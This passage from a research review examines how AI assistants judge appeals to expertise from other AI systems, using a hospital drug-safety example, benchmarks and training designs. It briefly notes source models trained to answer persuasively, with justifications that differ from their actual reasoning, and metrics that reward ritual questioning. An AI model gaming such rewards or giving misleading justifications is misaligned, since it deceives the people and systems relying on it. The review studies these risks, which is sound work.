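- a ledger that organized the same facts by source;
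- the ledger together with a general principle for weighting evidence, which was the same in every scenario and didn't reveal which account to choose.

The table shows the effect of swapping the sources' records in the versions that contained the relevant facts.

| Model | Original | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

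Repeating the facts near the point of decision helped both models, even though the scenario already included those facts and the models could report them. Organizing the facts by source added little. The principle added 39.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 for Qwen3.6-27B.

Swapping the two sources' records had a larger effect because the models followed the better source more often. Blanket distrust can't explain these gains, since a model that had only become more suspicious would have discounted both sources, and swapping their records would still have made little difference. The models still answered correctly every time when given a trusted record that settled the question, so the principle hadn't made them reject good evidence.

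The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not benefit in the same way. It identified the better source in about 86% of cases, but its swap effect never rose above 0.6 points. The principle did raise its responsiveness to independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The same advice can therefore change how one model uses track records and how another uses independence.

The version with irrelevant material is a useful control that other studies of instructions lack. In the original scenarios, the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 41.8 points. Irrelevant material alone cut this to 16.0, so a study without that version might have credited the whole improvement to the facts. By contrast, the ledger raised the effect of track records by 25 points more than the irrelevant material did. Tests of critical questions added to a model's instructions should likewise include a comparison with unrelated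 text of the same length.

The experiment was also easier than the hospital's problem. The scenarios stated every source's record as a fact, whereas the assistant might have only the coordinating agent's claim that the pharmacology model has a good record. The sources weren't AI systems, and their past reports were always relevant to the current one. A model that had learned to follow the better record mechanically would do well in the experiment, but it would make a mistake at the hospital if the pharmacology model had earned its record on healthy adults.

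### Asking, answering and acting

A critical question improves the assistant's decision only if the assistant asks it, answers it correctly and changes its belief accordingly. These are separate abilities. Basta and colleagues told models to ask for reasons but gave them no reasons to find. Pradhan and Goley's models could often find a flaw when asked for a review, but seldom looked for one while combining sources. The Qwen models could identify the more reliable source when asked, but didn't use that knowledge when choosing.

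A failure at any stage can leave the decision unchanged, so an assistant can score well on separate tests and still do poorly overall. Suppose the assistant asked about the pharmacology model's field in 60% of the cases where it mattered, interpreted 95% of the answers correctly, and acted on half of those it interpreted correctly. Asking would then improve about 28% of the decisions. Perfect interpretation would raise this to only 30%, while acting on every correctly interpreted answer would raise it to 57%.

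The three abilities therefore need different tests. A developer could test whether the assistant asks by giving it the coordinating agent's one-sentence message and a way to request records, then counting its requests. She could test whether it can answer by supplying the test results and asking whether they cover patients with kidney failure. To test whether it acts on the answer, she could change only the results, so that the pharmacology model scored 95% on such patients in one version and 68% in the other, and compare how often the assistant relayed the safety verdict.

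The last test has to include good answers to the assistant's questions as well as bad ones. An assistant that asks how the pharmacology model did on kidney patients, learns that it did very well and still refuses to accept its verdict is showing blanket distrust, even though it asked first. A good answer should make the assistant more willing to accept the verdict than it was before it asked.

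## Finding appeals to expertise in text and generating questions about them

The hospital assistant has to detect an appeal to expertise before it can question one. Argument mining, the automatic detection and classification of arguments in text, covers this step. Researchers in the field have also begun to test whether language models can write critical questions that fit a particular argument.

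### From a message to a set of questions

An argument-mining system turns ordinary text into a structure of claims and the reasons for or against them. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found two basic designs. Multi-step systems work in stages, passing each stage's output to the next. Single-step systems, now often a prompted language model, produce the whole structure at once. A multi-step system takes more work to build, but its developer can test each stage separately.

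An appeal to expertise needs four stages:

1. Detect that the text offers a reason for a claim.
2. Classify the argument as an argument from expert opinion.
3. Identify the expert, the field and the claim.
4. Write critical questions about them.

The coordinating agent's message makes the first three stages fairly easy. "According to" introduces a source, "specialist" presents it as an expert, "pharmacology" names a field, and the rest of the sentence is the claim. A message such as "Interaction check passed, so the patient can start the second drug" is harder, because it relies on a system's output without naming the system or calling it an expert.

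If each of the four stages independently succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only about 66% of the time. Missing the argument altogether is probably the worst error, because the assistant then asks nothing.

### How well people and machines recognize schemes

Even people find schemes hard to recognize. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) uses arguments from the 2016 US election debates and the BBC discussion programme *Moral Maze* that other researchers had already labelled with schemes. Walton and Wagemans were both on the team that labelled the election debates. For 9 of the 60 arguments in the sample, neither of two annotators could see how the text fitted its label. For the rest, the annotators filled in the blanks of the scheme, such as the expert and the claim. Their agreement on these was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, so identifying the parts seems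 easier than identifying the scheme.

Saha and Srihari (2023) ran a more direct test in *ArgU*. They gave an evaluator 30 arguments that already had scheme labels and asked for the most likely scheme for each. The evaluator chose the existing label for 16 of them. With so few arguments, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, and Saha and Srihari thought the evaluator was right in some of the disagreements.

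According to Calvo Figueras and Agerri, Feng and Hirst in 2011 and Lawrence and Reed in 2016 made the first attempts to classify argument schemes automatically. In 2021, Kondo and colleagues got only 27.5% accuracy with seven categories. Saha and Srihari then trained classifiers on 2,990 arguments that crowd workers had written for Kondo's team. One of the categories, "source authority", is close to the argument from expert opinion.

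They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of arguments labelled "source authority" that deserve the label) and recall $R$ (the share of real ones that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table gives two classifiers' scores for "source authority". One read the whole argument. The other read it without the passages that stated facts about the topic, so it had to rely on the argument's form.

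| Test | Whole argument | Facts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Same topics as in training | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Trained on five topics, tested on one other | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Trained on four topics, tested on two others | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Trained on two topics, tested on four others | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The crowd workers had built their arguments from only about 34 facts per topic, so a classifier could score well on familiar topics by memorizing which facts went with which scheme. The topics were public controversies such as gun control and school uniforms, so drug interactions would be new to these classifiers. The lower scores on unfamiliar topics are therefore a better guide to how they would do in a hospital.

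*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on the same categories without training them for the task. It reports F1 averaged over all seven categories, with no separate figure for "source authority". Three open-weight models (Mistral 22B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) scored between 0.13 and about 0.33, depending on the prompt. Random guessing would score about 0.14 at best.

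These scores probably understate what the models can do. Nearly all the labels came from the classifier that Saha and Srihari used to expand their collection to 69,428 arguments, and an evaluator accepted only 73% of a sample of 200. The lowest score, Qwen's 0.13, came from a prompt to reason step by step. With this prompt, in 78% of cases on the benchmark's reasoning tasks, Qwen ran out of space before answering, and Ajjour and colleagues substituted a random label for the missing answer.

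### Detecting fallacious appeals to authority

Fallacy detection sounds closer to what the assistant needs, since it aims to identify bad arguments. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested seven language models on seven datasets, again without task-specific training. GPT-4 did best overall, though much stronger models have appeared since. Its highest average F1 was about 0.8 on Reddit comments and on short question-and-answer pairs, 0.51 on examples from educational websites and 0.25 on news and posts about COVID-19.

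Llama 3 8B used the label "appeal to false authority" too often, and both it and GPT-4 sometimes wrongly applied it to appeals to popularity. An assistant that confused the two would ask the wrong questions. When told that nine systems agree, it should ask whether they reached their conclusions separately, but when the appeal is to a specialist system, it should ask about that system's record.

Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they can't supply information that the text lacks. Most of the examples in these collections are fallacious, so the main task is to name the fault, but the assistant has to decide whether there is a fault at all. For an appeal to authority, this usually depends on facts about the source. A classifier that reads only the message has to give the same label to a sound appeal and an unsound one with identical wording.

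Walton considered it fallacious to use an appeal to expertise to shut out questions, and wording can reveal an attempt to do this. A detector could reasonably flag "The specialist model has confirmed this, so no further checks are needed". But a model may leave that sentence out whether it relays the claim carefully or carelessly, so its absence is little reason to trust the source.

### Templates and free generation

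Calvo Figueras and Agerri's pilot compared two ways to produce critical questions, one of which was to fill in templates based on Walton's questions. The table shows the questions that their templates for expert opinion produce in the drug case, slightly reworded.

| Walton's question | Filled-in template |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Is the pharmacology model a genuine expert in drug interactions? |
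| Field | Is the safety of this combination relevant to drug interactions? |
| Opinion | Did the model really say that the drugs are safe together? Does the message quote it directly or leave out qualifications? Is its wording clear? |
| Trustworthiness | None |
| Consistency | Do other experts in drug interactions agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does the claim fit the known evidence about drug interactions? |

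The question about missing qualifications suits a one-sentence summary like the coordinating agent's. The usefulness of the field question depends on how precisely the system fills in the blank. It is nearly useless if the field is "drug interactions", because the answer will be yes, but it becomes useful if the field is "interactions in patients with kidney failure". The templates for expert opinion also have no question about the source's honesty or bias, although the list for another scheme, the argument from position to know, includes one.

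Templates also produce awkward sentences. The researchers corrected the grammar of 39% of the questions and discarded ten as meaningless, which left 129 questions about 51 arguments.

The other method was to ask language models for critical questions directly. Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, both now very old, produced 495 questions. People judged 308 of them relevant to the text, but only 137, or 28% of the total, were valid questions about one of the labelled arguments. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt reduced Zephyr's share of relevant questions from 68% to 29%, largely because it began to produce general questions that would suit any text, such as what assumptions an argument makes.

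The two methods also produced different kinds of questions. About 11% of the template questions were about the source, compared with 3% of the valid questions from the models. The models' questions were more often about evidence, consequences and the meaning of terms, and none of the template questions were about meaning. Definitions can matter in the drug case too, because "safe" might mean that no interaction exists or only that the risk is acceptable. But a model that rarely generates questions about sources would miss most of Walton's list unless someone gave it the list.

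### A benchmark for critical questions

In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) built a much larger collection of 220 texts and 4,976 questions generated with templates and a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialized in misinformation labelled a question "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if, for example, it misread the text or was too general. They found 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid.

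To measure agreement between annotators, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the last trial of the guidelines, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54. If both used the three labels in the proportions above, they would agree by chance on 45% of questions, so their kappa corresponds to agreement on about 75%. Trained people therefore often disagree about whether a question is useful, which limits how precisely anyone can score a model.

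Calvo Figueras and Agerri also had language models apply the three labels. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus 2, a small model built for evaluation. No model's kappa with the human labels exceeded 0.1, and neither examples nor fine-tuning helped much. One common error was accepting questions based on a misreading of the text. Donald Trump had said that the best person in his opponent's campaign was the mainstream media. A model took "the best person" to mean a member of her staff and asked how the media had influenced that person. Prometheus misread the remark in the same way and labeled the question useful. A developer who used such a judge to decide which questions to reward could easily reward bad ones.

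The benchmark therefore uses a simpler comparison, in which a program looks for a question with the same meaning among those that people have already labelled and gives the new question the same label. If nothing matches, the new question counts as not useful. Eleven models wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. The table gives the results for six of the models, averaged over three ways of matching questions. The diversity score depends on how much a model's questions can be compressed, and repetitive questions lower it.

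| Model | Useful questions | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.17 |
| o4-mini | 54.1% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 52.0% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 41.8% | 0.31 |

Each run produced only 102 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The order of the top five could easily be due to chance.

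A stock question can be as good as an original one if the model asks it about a suitable claim, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a fixed list. Claude's questions varied little, but it did well because it chose the claims well. It kept asking what evidence supported a particular claim, which is essentially Walton's backup evidence question. Half of the questions from the two Qwen models also followed one of two patterns, but these models chose less suitable claims.

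These results only cover models up to spring 2025. The *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, run by HiTZ, the researchers' centre at the University of the Basque Country, accepts results from newer systems. A current model might do much better, but the scoring could hide part of the improvement. HiTZ counts a question as invalid if it isn't similar enough to any labelled one, so a model loses points for a good question that the labelled set doesn't cover.

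### Writing many questions and choosing three

A 2025 competition shows how large this effect can be. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports a top score of 67.6% after people labelled the questions that the scoring program couldn't match. The winners, Favero, Frases and colleagues (*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, 2025), entered three versions of their system, and automatic scoring alone gave the best of them only 50.0%.

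In Favero and colleagues' system, one model wrote several questions and another chose the best three. They developed it with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and Gemma 2 9B as the judge. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o raised the automatic test score from 36.3% to 44.1%, and using GPT-4o for both roles raised it to 50.0%.

Generating useful questions worked much better than selecting them. In an experiment with eight candidate questions per text, choosing three at random gave 55.9% useful questions, and Gemma's choices gave 59.3%. Perfect choices would have given 93.5%, so the candidates nearly always included three useful questions, but Gemma achieved only about 9% of the possible improvement over chance. *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025* (El Baff, Opitz and Diallo, 2025) also found that changing how models evaluated the questions made no difference to usefulness.

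A weak judge is less of a problem for appeals to expertise than it was in the competition, because Walton's list has only six questions and the assistant can ask them all if asking takes little effort. If each answer requires a search through records or a pharmacist's time, the assistant has to choose which questions to ask, which the systems in the competition did badly.

Three of the four best teams used labels telling the writer which schemes a text contained, according to Calvo Figueras and colleagues. These teams may have differed from the rest in other ways too, so the labels may not explain their success. Favero and colleagues tested the labels directly on 79 texts.

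| Information given to the writer | Useful questions after selection |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All of the text's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| Each scheme in a separate prompt | 51.6% |
| One prompt with schemes and one without, results merged | 62.4% |

Schemes did not help on their own. The merged set did best, and 81% of the questions the judge chose from it came from the prompt with schemes. The merged set had twice as many candidates, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because generating more candidates per prompt didn't help in a separate experiment. A difference of about 5 points on 79 texts could be partly due to chance. The results are some reason to give a model Walton's questions and also let it write its own, but they are weak evidence that schemes improve the questions.

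### Political debates and hospital messages

Little of this evidence comes from appeals to expertise. The pilot's 21 texts contained one argument from expert opinion, and the two full collections it drew from contained 8 among roughly 500 arguments. The later benchmark adds online discussions, many of them about airline policies, and reports results by the origin of the text instead of by scheme. A model could therefore get a good score even if it wrote bad questions about experts. Corpora of machine-written arguments, such as NLAS-multi, could supply more examples, but an argument written to fit a scheme is probably easier to recognize than one made in passing.

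All of the texts are by people arguing in public, and the benchmark's rules suit that setting. A question is invalid if it introduces a concept that the text doesn't mention. This stops a model from changing the subject of a political debate, but in the hospital it would exclude the most important question, "Does this hold for a patient with failing kidneys?" The coordinating agent's message mentions only the pharmacology model and the two drugs, so the assistant can ask this question only by combining the message with what it knows about the patient. A benchmark for receiving models would have to include such background and reward questions that use it.

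It would also have to test what happens after a question is asked, because a question counts as useful as long as its answer could challenge the argument. Training or prompting a model with critical questions may improve its reasoning, but the benchmark doesn't measure this. "What evidence supports the safety verdict?" would earn the same score whether the coordinating agent cited two relevant trials, cited an invented one or never replied.

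## Training models to ask the questions and use the answers

A developer can get a model to use critical questions by putting them in its prompt or by training it to ask them without a reminder. Prompting takes much less work, and researchers tried it first.

### Critical-Questions-of-Thought

In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had models ask critical questions about their own reasoning. They based the questions on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, not on Walton's scheme for expert opinion. In Toulmin's model, a warrant is the reason the data support a claim. In his example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is British, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda were British citizens under the law of the time.

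The procedure has four steps:

1. The model plans how to solve a problem and divides its reasoning into premises and conclusions, but doesn't answer yet.
2. It asks eight yes-or-no questions about the plan, such as whether evidence or accepted facts support the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them.
3. It counts the positive answers. If there are at least seven, it goes on, and otherwise it makes a new plan. After five attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten it goes on with its latest plan regardless.
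4. It follows the plan and gives its final answer.

Castagna and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The procedure raised the models' average grade from 8.03 to 8.40 on reasoning and from 9.04 to 9.55 on mathematics. Telling the models to think step by step hardly changed either average.

The critical questions don't account for all of this improvement. Two of the models kept nearly half of it when they made a plan and followed it without questioning it. Adding the questions raised the average grade by between 0.1 and 0.45 points. With 20 answers per test, a 0.1 increase in the average is two points in total. The full procedure also let a model try up to ten plans, so some of the remaining gain may come from the extra attempts.

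A more basic limit of the procedure is that the model answers its own questions. Castagna and colleagues found that the procedure made the model more likely to settle on a correct answer, but they never saw it produce an answer the model couldn't have given without it. That is useful for a logic puzzle, where the problem contains all the necessary information. But the hospital assistant can't work out by reflection how often the pharmacology model is right about patients with failing kidneys.

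Later prompting systems applied critical questions to other people's arguments. For example, in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025) had a model fill in the template of a Walton scheme, write questions from it and choose the three most helpful. This brings back Walton's schemes, but the system stops after choosing the questions.

### Learning to reconstruct arguments

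Before a model can question an argument, it has to identify what the argument assumes. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained models to do this by reconstructing arguments, which means writing out every premise, including the unstated ones, so that the conclusion follows. The coordinating agent's message might become:

- The pharmacology model is an expert in drug interactions.
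- It asserts that the two drugs are safe together.
- If an expert in drug interactions asserts that two drugs are safe together, they are.
- Therefore, the two drugs are safe together.

The third premise, which the message leaves out, is much like the conditional in Wehr's deductive version. Most of Walton's questions challenge this premise or the first, so writing out both premises helps a model work out what to ask about.

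Ryu and colleagues built an engine called GAAR to produce training examples. A language model looks for fallacies in an argument, drafts a reconstruction of the argument and translates it into formal logic. A separate program checks that the premises entail the conclusion and deletes any premise that the proof doesn't need. The language model translates the result back into English, and a judge model checks that it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If a draft fails, the engine returns it with feedback. For example, one argument held that abortion should be legal because contraception is legal and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first draft of the reconstruction included a premise so general that it also covered celibacy, and the second draft narrowed that premise.

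GAAR can guide the drafting with either four general types of argument or Walton's 60 schemes, which include the argument from expert opinion. Walton's schemes gave no advantage. A judge model preferred the version that used them in 46.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

GAAR used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its language model to produce Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns, language models and other sources. The average reconstruction has about eight premises, roughly two-fifths of them unstated in the original text.

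Ryu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on these reconstructions, and then on each of seven reasoning tasks. The table compares them with models trained only on the tasks. The scores are percentages, either accuracy or F1.

| Task | 4B, task only | 4B, Arguinas first | 8B, task only | 8B, Arguinas first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
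| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Argument quality (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Novelty of an argument | 52.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Finding an unstated premise | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Legal reasoning | 47.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

Every score rose, but only the gain in legal reasoning was large for both models. Two older, simpler reconstruction datasets also produced most of that gain, so it doesn't depend on GAAR's method. Ryu and colleagues also trained two models that could already follow instructions, and tested them without training them on the tasks. Of the 14 scores, 11 rose, but one model's legal reasoning score fell from 65.4 to 61.8.

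None of the seven tasks involves deciding whether to believe a source. Ryu and colleagues also left fallacious arguments out of the training because including them lowered the scores. They attribute the drop to the tests containing few fallacies. A hospital assistant will receive bad arguments as well as good ones, so its developer would have a reason to include fallacious arguments in the training.

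### Training against both errors

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to avoid both accepting wrong answers from others and rejecting right ones. They call the method persuasion-balanced training.

The training data come from conversations in which two small models discuss a trivia question. Each model first answers alone. They then take turns as persuader and listener, for up to four turns in total. The persuader's instructions are to use logic, appeal to emotion or establish its credibility, and the listener's are to be accepting or resistant. Each instruction produces its own reply, so the conversation branches into a tree. Each reply $y$ then gets the score

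$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y'),$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that come directly after it. A reply therefore earns credit for any correct answers it leads to. For example, "I disagree" contains no answer, but it scores well if the conversation then arrives at the right one.

The researchers compared alternative replies to the same message and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score. This usually rewarded the listener for holding firm if it had started with the right answer and for giving way if it had started with the wrong one. There were more examples of holding firm, so the researchers discarded some to make the numbers equal. They also trained versions on only one kind of example. The table shows how often each version ended with the right answer when another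 speaker challenged a correct answer or corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | Accept only | 21% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 65% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 53% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accept only | 28% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 55% | 19% |
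| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept only | 42% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 51% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Training models only to resist reduced their acceptance of corrections by 40 to 48 points, probably because a model can satisfy such training by rejecting everything, without considering whether the other speaker is right. The 70B model even became slightly worse at keeping correct answers, and in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. Training models only to accept did less damage, but it made two of the three models easier to mislead and helped only the largest model accept corrections.

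Balanced training gave all three models their best overall results. If every wrong final answer counts as giving way or refusing a correction, the 70B model's $d'$ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3, so it got better at telling valid corrections from false claims rather than just resisting more often. A test that used only misinformation would have made training only to resist look better than balanced training, because the 70B model adopted 15% of false claims after the former and 23% after the latter, compared with 61% when untrained.

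But the models learned to pick whichever answer they found more plausible, not to judge sources. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict when the balanced 8B model would change its answer 96% of the time, using only the probabilities the model itself gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Picking the more plausible answer works for trivia because the model has often seen the facts before. If the assistant knows almost nothing about a pair of drugs, though, it may find "safe" and "dangerous" equally plausible, and this training doesn't teach it to look at the pharmacology model's record. The persuaders sometimes claimed to be credible, but the listener had no way to check.

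### Scoring the answers

To train a model on critical questions, a developer needs some way to score what happens after the model asks them. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard format for recording an AI system's reasoning, and one of its measures is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{critical questions answered}}{\text{critical questions that apply}}.$$

If all six of Walton's questions apply to the hospital message and the coordinating agent answers three, the coverage is 0.5. The format also records whether the source or the evaluator supplied a missing part of the source's argument. This would show when an assistant had made up answers to questions about the pharmacology model.

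Coverage would make a poor reward on its own because it counts answers regardless of their content. "It was right about 68% of kidney patients" raises coverage as much as "It was right about 98%". Chang and Chang warn against training on the overall score that includes this measure, because a system could raise the score without reasoning any better. They also point out that a record citing an invented trial could pass their checks, which test consistency rather than truth. TRACE is a design with no experimental results yet, but it includes a test that would suit training better. An evaluator removes the decisive evidence to see whether the verdict changes, and rewords the rhetoric to see whether the verdict stays the same.

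Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, score the quality of the answers. Their protocol has four phases:

1. A model gives its verdict on a moral dilemma, with its reasons.
2. A judge model identifies which of Walton's schemes the argument follows and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the case.
3. The first model answers the questions.
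4. Two judge models assess whether the answers are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas. The judges found that a defence failed at least one criterion in 18% of assessments, and they agreed about this 90% of the time. GPT-5.4, which was also one of the judges, failed in 1% of assessments, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55%. Most failing defences gave insufficient reasons, and the weaker defences contained more words like "might" and "could". The models usually qualified their claims under questioning instead of contradicting themselves.

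Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones, which would be a serious problem in a hospital. Suppose the assistant asks the pharmacology model about its field, and the model replies that its verdict may not hold for patients with failing kidneys. This is probably the most useful thing it could say, but the model could lose marks for weakening its original claim.

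Both methods grade the system that makes the argument. In the hospital, that would be the pharmacology model or the coordinating agent, and either could get an excellent grade even if the assistant ignored its argument. Training the assistant requires scoring the assistant's final conclusion.

### A design assembled from published parts

There appears to be no published work that trains a model to apply the expert-opinion questions to claims from AI sources. Most of the necessary parts exist, however, and a developer could assemble them into a training method with five features:

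- Each appeal to expertise has a twin that is identical except for the answer to one critical question.
- The model can look up the answer, at a small cost, in records that the source system doesn't control.
- The reward depends on the accuracy of the model's final belief, and asking a question earns nothing in itself.
- Sound and unsound appeals are equally common.
- The final tests use fields and source labels that did not appear in training.

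This method combines existing techniques and has not been tested. The twins come from experiments that swap two sources' track records, and the equal numbers come from persuasion-balanced training. The conversation trees could also be useful, because they give a question credit for what it leads to. For each message, the developer would have the assistant try several replies, such as accepting the verdict, rejecting it, looking up a record or asking for the original report. The developer would then continue each conversation to its end and train the assistant to prefer the replies that led to more accurate beliefs.

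Stengel-Eskin and colleagues score a branch by adding up all its correct replies, so a long conversation can score higher than a short one that reaches the same answer. Using that formula here would reward the assistant for prolonging the conversation. The developer should instead score only the final belief and subtract a penalty for lookups.

### A matched pair from the drug case

Suppose the assistant receives the coordinating agent's usual message about a patient with failing kidneys. The hospital keeps a registry of test results for each version of the pharmacology model. In one twin, the registry shows that this version assesses 98% of drug pairs correctly for such patients, and in the other, 68%. Everything else is the same, including the model's excellent overall score.

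Suppose half of the drug pairs are safe and the model is equally accurate on safe and dangerous pairs. After a verdict of "safe", the assistant should be 98% confident that the pair is safe in the first twin and 68% confident in the second. Under the earlier threshold of 20/21 (about 95%), it should approve the combination in the first twin and refer it to a pharmacist in the second.

A simple penalty for inaccurate beliefs is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the drugs are safe together and 0 if they aren't. An assistant that says 0.98 gets a large penalty in the rare cases where the good source is wrong, but no other number would give a lower average penalty over many cases. The table gives the average penalty for five policies when the twins are equally common and each lookup adds 0.01 to the penalty.

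| Policy | Belief with the good record | Belief with the poor record | Average penalty, including lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the record and uses it | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.129 |
| Never looks | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.141 |
| Looks up the record and ignores it | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.151 |
| Always trusts the source | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.164 |
| Always distrusts the source | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.164 |

The assistant does best when it asks questions and uses the answers. Always trusting the other system is as bad as always distrusting it, so neither is an easy way to raise the reward.

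Half of the sources should have good records, but each source has to be right as often as its record indicates. If the developer made half of each source's verdicts wrong, a source with a 98% record would be right only 50% of the time in training, and the assistant would learn that records are worthless.

She also has to stop the assistant from relying only on its own knowledge, as the trivia models did. She could use made-up drugs, so that the assistant has no knowledge of them and the source's record is the only useful evidence. She would also need to include some real drugs, or the assistant might learn to ignore its own knowledge.

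### Ritual questions

A model might learn to ask questions out of habit and then answer as it would have anyway. Rewarding coverage would encourage this, including the use of all-purpose questions like those Calvo Figueras and Agerri filtered out. Here, asking such questions only lowers the reward. In the table, looking up the record and ignoring it is worse than never looking it up.

The penalty for each lookup has to be small, though. In the example, the lookup reduces the average penalty by 0.0225 before its own penalty is added. If the assistant had no idea which of Walton's six questions mattered, looking up all six would add 0.06, and it would do better not to look up any. The training cases should therefore contain clues, such as the patient's kidney results, that make one question more relevant than the others.

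The assistant might also stop asking if bad answers were rare. Suppose only 5% of sources had the poor record. An assistant that never looked up the record would state a 0.965 probability that the source is right. Looking would reduce its average penalty by only about 0.004, less than half the penalty for a lookup. But without looking, it would approve every combination, including those where the source is wrong 32% of the time.

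The squared penalty fails to capture this danger because it doesn't depend on how harmful each mistake is. If withholding a safe combination causes 1 unit of harm and approving a dangerous one causes 20, looking first reduces the average harm from 0.70 to 0.41. A hospital should therefore reward good decisions as well as accurate beliefs.

### Learned distrust of the word "expert"

The assistant could also learn a shortcut from the labels. Suppose the developer, wanting to teach caution, gave 80% of the "specialist" systems poor records and 80% of the other systems good ones. The assistant could then learn to state a confidence of 0.74 in a specialist's verdict and 0.92 in any other system's, without looking anything up. In a hospital, it would reject many good specialists.

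To prevent this, good and poor records should be equally common under every label. The developer can check the result by changing "specialist pharmacology model" to "general-purpose chatbot" while the registry entry stays the same. The assistant's belief shouldn't change, because the test results already show how reliable the system is.

The right behavior is less clear when the registry has no entry. Specialist systems may be more accurate than general ones, and if they are, an assistant that had learned to ignore labels would discard useful evidence. The developer would have to measure how accurate real systems with each label are, because choosing convenient numbers for the training data wouldn't settle the question.

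A model can learn many other shortcuts, such as relying on the length of a message or the layout of a registry. Testing it on new fields and labels would reveal some of them. For example, a developer could train it on medicine and law and test it on engineering, with sources called "validated agents" instead of "specialists". She could also leave one of Walton's questions out of training and test the model on it. Models that use information about independence don't always use track records, so a model that has learned five of the questions may not have learned the sixth.

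The trained model should also do better than an untrained one with good instructions, since giving two Qwen models a general principle for weighing evidence was enough to make them use track records much more. GPT-6 Sol already follows track records stated in the prompt, so training may help the strongest models most by teaching them to look for records that a message leaves out.

### Sources that learn to give convincing answers

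If assistants learn to ask questions, the systems they ask may learn to answer persuasively. A developer has a reason to train its pharmacology model to be believed if the model loses business whenever an assistant doubts it. Results from Henselmans and colleagues suggest that a capable model could answer persuasively, since several models almost always defended their verdicts adequately on dilemmas with no agreed answer. A good defence may also differ from the reasoning that produced the verdict. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, a model's justification followed a different scheme from its earlier reasoning.

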